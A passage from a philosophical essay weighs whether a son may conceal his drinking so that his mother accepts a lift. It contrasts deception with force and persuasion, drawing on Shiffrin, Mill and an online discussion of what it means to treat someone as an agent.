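One advantage of force over deception is that the person usually knows about it. If the son locked his mother in the house, she could shout, ring her daughter or call the police, and somebody might tell him that he was wrong. If he hides the beers, she doesn't know there is anything to object to, so he never hears her objections. Deception also gets her to carry out his plan herself, by walking to the car and fastening her seat belt, whereas a locked door would stop her from acting on her decision.

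Force can injure and terrify people, though, so a brief lie is sometimes kinder. If the officer at the bridge could stop the man by shouting that he had dropped his wallet, that would be better than tackling him. The officer could explain a minute later, and the man could still cross if he wanted to. The son intends to explain only once it is too late for his mother to get out of the car, if he explains at all.

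Persuasion gives the other person a chance to answer. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin contrasts it with paternalism because someone who persuades offers reasons and asks the other person to change his mind. Letting people do what they like may show less respect than arguing with them. Adults often go along with what a small child says because they don't expect the child to have reasons worth discussing. A son who said "Fine, suit yourself" without asking why his mother was afraid would leave her free to choose but would not be taking her seriously.

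Talking to her would also test his claims about her. She might have reasons he hasn't considered, or agree to come once he had passed a breathalyser test. She might also listen carefully and still refuse, and then he would miss his plane. But he already expects her to refuse, which suggests that he is avoiding the conversation because he would lose the argument rather than for lack of time.

### When the judge benefits

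One commenter in an online discussion of the case found the son's silence easier to accept in the retirement-home version, where only he benefits. The commenter argued that treating an adult like a child is appropriate only if she lacks the capacity to decide. In the commenter's view, the selfish son at least treats his mother as an agent, though an adversarial one.

Another participant replied that if the son thought of her as an agent, he would want to respect her wishes and tell her, perhaps hoping for a compromise. A third pointed out that they were using "agent" in different senses. In game theory, an agent is anyone who pursues goals, including an opponent. In moral and political talk, calling someone an agent implies that others should let her make her own decisions and not conspire to keep her ignorant.

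The selfish version may well be less insulting, but that does not make it more permissible. Poker players may deceive one another because they have all agreed to play a game that allows it, whereas the mother has only agreed to a lift. The son no longer has to show that his silence serves her goals, but he still needs some other justification. Her irrationality does not provide one, just as a customer's poor arithmetic does not entitle a shopkeeper to short-change them.

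If the mother were about to grab the steering wheel, her son could stop her to protect himself, whether or not she was being rational. But she doesn't wrong him by refusing to ride with him. If she knew about the beers, she could also release him from his promise to drive her home. Mill would leave people alone with most of their follies, but he condemns duplicity towards others and considers it a vice to have the egotism that "decides all doubtful questions in its own favour".

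Whoever benefits, the son is exposing his mother to a risk she would refuse. The officer at the bridge and the parents who hide the chocolate interfere to keep someone out of danger, but the son interferes to get his mother into a car that is at least slightly more dangerous because he has been drinking. Mill holds that an act is no longer a purely personal matter once it creates a definite risk of damage to someone else. He would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. A driver with a passenger is more like the policeman. The son therefore cannot defend his driving as his own business, and the decision to stay out of the car is his mother's to make.

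He could reply that all drivers impose small risks on other people without asking them, and that after two beers he is no more dangerous than many tired drivers. If he is right about his driving, this may be a fair answer to a pedestrian, whose permission he could hardly seek. But he could ask his mother, who is standing next to him, and he is keeping quiet because he knows what she would say. Even if the extra risk is tiny, she would be taking it without knowing. If he told her, she could still decide that the flight was worth it.
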